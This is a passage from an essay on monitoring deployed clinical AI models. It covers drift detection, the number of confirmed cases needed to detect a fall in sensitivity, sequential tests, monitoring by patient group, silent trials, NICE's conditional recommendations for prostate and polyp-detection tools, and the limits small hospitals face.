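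Two of the seven hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test in 2015, the kind of change that Finlayson and colleagues had used to illustrate dataset shift, but the detector found no shift. The new test may have made no difference to this model, or it may have changed what a given prediction meant without changing the distribution of predictions, in which case the detector could not have detected it. Detection also depended on the time window. A comparison of the whole pandemic period with earlier years showed no shift, but a 14-day window showed one in April 2020.

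Subasri and colleagues then let the detector trigger retraining. This worked better than retraining at fixed intervals, and retraining on the previous 60 days of data worked best. Longer periods led the model to lose earlier knowledge or to fit chance patterns. They report that during the pandemic, retraining gave an AUROC 0.44 higher than leaving the model unchanged. This is hard to believe because AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less. It scored between 0.75 and 0.87 on patients from 2019 and 2020 in the five diagnostic groups for which they give figures. Retraining may well have helped, but a hospital should not expect a gain of the reported size.

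### How many confirmed cases a hospital needs

A hospital can measure errors directly only by comparing predictions with confirmed outcomes. This takes more patients than one might expect. Say a model had a sensitivity of 85% when the hospital bought it, and the hospital wants to know if sensitivity has fallen to 75%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The number of confirmed cases it needs is approximately

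n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

where p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one. The 1.645 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. With p₀ = 0.85 and p₁ = 0.75, n is 91, and the hospital should raise an alarm if the model misses 20 or more of the 91 cases.

Only patients with the condition count towards the 91. The hospital does not know in advance who they are, so it has to establish the true diagnosis for many more than 91 patients.

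| Fall in sensitivity | Confirmed cases | Labelled patients if 7% have the condition | Labelled patients if 1% have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% to 65% | 25 | about 360 | 2,500 |
| 85% to 75% | 91 | 1,300 | 9,100 |
| 85% to 80% | 342 | about 4,900 | 34,200 |

The health system in the American haemorrhage study had between eight and nine bleeds a day, so it would reach 91 in under two weeks. A hospital that scans 20 patients a day, 1% of whom have a bleed, would need 15 months.

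Checking only the flagged patients would be much cheaper, but it would not find the cases the model missed. Also checking a small random sample of unflagged patients would find few of those cases. If 1% of 10,000 patients have the condition and the model's sensitivity is 85%, it would miss 15 cases. If about 9,000 patients are unflagged, a random sample of 1,000 of them would contain one or two of the missed cases on average.

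### Repeated tests and late outcomes

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal tests that have known error rates. They distinguish between testing whether performance has fallen below a fixed limit and testing whether it has fallen by more than a tolerable amount since deployment. The calculation above is for the first kind of test. The second needs more data because it compares two periods, and the performance figures for both are uncertain. Detecting the same fall would take about 197 cases in each period, even if the hospital tolerates no decline.

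The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. A hospital that tests a sound model every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). The hospital could lower that chance to 5% by requiring stronger evidence before each alarm, but it would then need about 171 confirmed cases per test instead of 91.

Another solution is for the hospital to keep a running score, starting at 1. For each confirmed case, it multiplies the score by 1.67 (0.25/0.15) if the model missed the case and by 0.88 (0.75/0.85) if the model caught it. Each factor is the probability of that result at 75% sensitivity divided by its probability at 85%. While sensitivity stays at 85%, the expected score stays at 1, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the hospital checks. If sensitivity is 75% from the start, the score reaches 20 after a little over 90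 confirmed cases on average.

Statisticians call this kind of score an e-value, and Dolin and colleagues point to methods based on e-values for hospitals that run many monitors at once. The score shrinks while the model does well, so a decline that starts after a good year takes longer to detect. A CUSUM chart, a method from factory quality control, avoids this by never letting the score fall below its starting value, but even a sound model will eventually set off a false alarm.

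None of these methods can use an outcome before it is known. *DEPLOYR* describes software at Stanford that stores each prediction and later looks up what happened to the patient. For a model that predicts readmission within 30 days, the software has to wait 30 days. If the hospital also needs a month to collect enough cases, a fall in sensitivity will go unnoticed for about two months. For a cancer that takes two years to become apparent, the hospital could replace the version of the model under test before the outcomes are known.

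Hospitals can use substitute measures that are available sooner, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90, or billing codes instead of a doctor's review. Dolin and colleagues warn that these substitutes may be inaccurate or become less reliable over time. The first Epic sepsis model has already shown the problem with billing codes.

Treatment can also make a correct warning look false, mainly when a model predicts future events. If doctors prevent a predicted kidney injury, the record shows no injury. A brain bleed, however, remains visible on the original scan even after surgery. It is therefore much easier to guarantee the behaviour of a model that detects existing disease than of one that predicts future disease.

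### Patient groups

Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Software for Prostate MRI Offer Consistent Performance*, reports on software for finding prostate cancers that need treatment. Its AUROC was 0.813 among 600 patients overall but significantly lower among men on active surveillance, which means doctors were monitoring their known cancer instead of treating it. The overall figure would mislead a clinic that mostly follows such men.

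Monitoring each group separately requires many more labelled patients. If a group accounts for 10% of cases, the hospital needs 910 confirmed cases overall to get 91 from that group, which means labelling 13,000 patients at a prevalence of 7%. The hospital can label fewer patients overall by choosing more of them from that group, but it must then weight the results correctly.

The measured overall error rate also depends on the mix of patients in the sample. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of men and 20% of women, and the hospital checks 90 men and 10 women each month because that was once its patient mix. The measured error rate is 11%. If the patient mix reverses and the sampling doesn't change, the true rate becomes 19% but the measured rate stays at 11%. Kore and colleagues use a similar example to argue for monitoring inputs even when labels are available. This seems to me the best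 argument for it, because the hospital can learn from a drift alarm that its sampling plan is out of date.

Dolin and colleagues propose a test for errors that move from one patient group to another while the total stays the same. The hospital marks each prediction as right or wrong, then tests whether the combination of patients' characteristics and correctness has changed. A change in the patient mix alone can also set off the test, so an alarm does not prove that performance fell in any group. After an alarm, Dolin and colleagues would search for the groups in which performance fell most. A hospital that tests 20 groups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent decline even if the model's performance has not changed, so it should confirm any finding on new patients.

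A data audit can help a hospital choose in advance which groups to monitor. NICE advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments and technologies to use. Its *Equality and health inequality impact assessment* (2026) for prostate imaging tools considers whether results will generalise when developers' data included too few patients from particular groups. If an auditor finds that a dataset contains few Black men, for example, the hospital can start by looking for errors in that group.

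### What clinicians do with the output

A model with a sensitivity of 85% can help at most 51% of patients with the condition if staff act on only 60% of its correct alerts. If staff tire of the alerts and that 60% falls to 30%, the benefit halves while the model's accuracy stays the same. Dolin and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals also track treatment patterns, delays and patient outcomes, although their statistical tests do not cover these.

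How often clinicians overrule the model is harder to interpret. If they never do, the model may be excellent or they may have stopped thinking about its answers. Rotalinti and colleagues imagine a speech-based test for Alzheimer's disease that wrongly flags people with unfamiliar accents, and doctors who believe it even when standard memory tests suggest otherwise. A hospital with confirmed diagnoses can compare how often clinicians overrule wrong alerts with how often they overrule correct ones. If the two rates are similar, clinicians are not catching the model's mistakes.

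### What a behavioural guarantee would need

Dolin and colleagues' tests assume that the model is performing acceptably until the data show otherwise. This is reasonable for raising an alarm, but the absence of an alarm doesn't guarantee that the model is performing acceptably. With just 10 confirmed cases, a hospital would raise an alarm only if the model missed four or more, so a drop in sensitivity to 75% would go undetected 78% of the time.

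For a guarantee, the hospital should reverse the burden of proof and assume that sensitivity is no better than 75% until the data show that it is. Ten cases are then too few even if the model catches all of them, because a model with a sensitivity of 75% would do that 5.6% of the time. With 103 cases, the model passes if it catches at least 85, and one with a true sensitivity of 85% has an 80% chance of passing. A guarantee for a brain-bleed detector might look like this, with invented figures:

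| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Limit on error | Sensitivity above 75% on this hospital's scans, with 95% confidence |
| Sampling plan | Every quarter, a radiologist's diagnosis for 1,500 consecutive scans, whether flagged or not |
| Trigger | An investigation if the model fails the quarterly test or the alert rate doubles; suspension if it catches fewer than 75% of the bleeds in the sample |
| Authority | The head of radiology or a named deputy can switch the detector off the same day |

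The result describes the past quarter, and applying it to the next one assumes that nothing important changes. Monitoring inputs and outputs takes little effort and is most useful here, because it can reveal some of the changes that would make the result obsolete.

Rotalinti and colleagues also recommend a warning threshold and a higher threshold for action. A sudden, large drift in a diagnostic system might justify temporary suspension, while a slow, small one might need only closer monitoring and a planned recalibration. They think hospitals and makers should be able to revise the thresholds as the consequences become clearer. Allowing revisions is sensible, provided nobody relaxes a threshold just because the model has crossed it.

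According to Rotalinti and colleagues, emerging guidance makes the manufacturer primarily responsible for monitoring, and regulators generally enforce this duty through audits instead of monitoring devices themselves. But someone at the hospital needs the power to stop using a model. Early in the pandemic, Michigan Medicine paused its sepsis alerts in response to nurses' complaints. If it had waited for a statistically significant fall in sensitivity, the alerts would probably have continued for much longer. The person in charge should therefore be free to act on a credible report, and staff should know how to work without the model.

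### Testing before go-live

A hospital can run most of these tests before any clinician sees a prediction. In a local validation, it applies the model to its own past patients and compares the predictions with their diagnoses. The sample sizes are the same as above. The hospital can also choose an alert threshold and estimate how many alerts its staff would get each day.

Stored records can be misleading because they may include results that arrived after the model would have made its prediction. A silent trial avoids this problem by running the model on live data while hiding its output from clinicians. This exposes missing codes, slow connections and late laboratory results. It also gives the hospital a baseline of outcomes that the alerts have not influenced, for use in later comparisons. Wong and colleagues tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model this way.

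A silent trial would need about 1,500 patients to produce 103 cases at a prevalence of 7%, and 10,300 patients at 1%. A silent trial cannot show how clinicians will respond to the alerts, so a cautious hospital would next switch them on in a few wards and compare those wards with the rest.

### Monitoring in practice

Dolin and colleagues cite a 2024 review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools included a plan for surveillance after deployment. The review examined gaps in reporting, so some makers may have had plans that they did not publish.

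Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US all moved more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use during 2026. Harvey expects patients and developers to benefit only if authorities properly enforce and fund the monitoring.

In the UK, NICE can recommend a product for a fixed period on the condition that evidence is collected while it is in use. NICE's *Final scope* for the prostate imaging assessment explains that a product can get this recommendation if it already has regulatory approval and could meet a national need. NICE then takes the new evidence into account when it reassesses the product for routine use.

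NICE published its draft guidance on AI tools for spotting prostate cancer on 23 October 2026, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to NICE draft guidance and evidence generation plan*. pharmaphorum's *Five AI tools to spot prostate cancer backed for NHS use* reports that the NHS could use five products for two years: AI-Rad Companion Prostate MR, DeepHealth Prostate, ProstatID, Prostate Intelligence and QP-Prostate. NICE wants more research on two others, hProstate and mdProstate, before the NHS uses them. The makers of the five products will have to demonstrate their tools' accuracy in real-world settings and their effects on the number of biopsies, waiting times, radiologists' workload and patient outcomes.

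Healthcare Today's *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer* (2026) reports that radiologists would still review every scan, and that NICE's committee wants to know how the tools perform in routine practice. The urologist Prabhakar Rajan told the Science Media Centre that finding suspicious areas well is not the same as improving patient outcomes. Rajan also wants evidence that the tools work equally well across patient groups and NHS settings.

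NICE has taken the same approach to software that helps doctors find polyps in the bowel. The *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* covers six products. The NHS can use them while evidence accumulates, but not for people with inflammatory bowel disease or Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of bowel cancer. That restriction helps to keep the patients similar to those for whom evidence exists. In another such plan, NICE says it will contact the companies within six months to confirm that they have arranged to generate the evidence, and then once a year.

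These plans cover performance, clinicians' work and patient outcomes, which is more than a data-quality certificate could cover. But an annual check on the companies' progress can't replace local monitoring, because a hospital whose scanner software changes in the second month would still have to notice the effect itself.

### Small hospitals

The strongest practical objection to this monitoring is the clinician time it requires. If a clinician needs five minutes to confirm each diagnosis, one test of one model takes 108 hours for 1,300 patients and 758 hours, or about 19 working weeks, for 9,100.

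Monitoring takes much less work where ordinary care already supplies the diagnosis. A radiologist reads every scan for bleeding anyway, so the hospital mainly has to link each report to the detector's output. It should still have someone check a sample of the links and reports, because the haemorrhage study may have contained labelling errors.

Kore and colleagues suggest using drift alarms to decide when to pay for labels. This would save money, but small hospitals collect images slowly, so their detectors are the least sensitive. Concept drift may also fail to trigger an alarm. A hospital could also label only the patients whose diagnoses would be most informative. Dolin and colleagues favour research on such methods, which can make a test more powerful without raising its false-alarm rate. However, the error rate among patients chosen for being difficult doesn't measure the hospital's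 overall error rate.

Small hospitals could also pool their results. Ten hospitals that each label 130 patients would together reach 1,300. But if the model's sensitivity is 85% at nine of them and 50% at the tenth, the average is 81.5%, and the pooled test will probably miss the low sensitivity at the tenth. Pooling works best among hospitals with similar patients and equipment. ECRI's project for the FDA may eventually show how much results vary between sites.

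Manufacturers could pay for monitoring, since they profit from the device and already have monitoring duties under provisions such as Article 72 of the AI Act. But they would still need outcome data from hospitals, and they would have a reason to judge their own products favorably. An independent group with access to the hospitals' records would be more credible.

A hospital with ten confirmed cases a year has too few to verify a useful limit on a detector's error rate by itself. It could still reasonably use the detector as a second reader if pooled results from similar hospitals are good and the detector's alert rate at the hospital is steady. It would have much less reason to let the detector decide which scans radiologists don't review.
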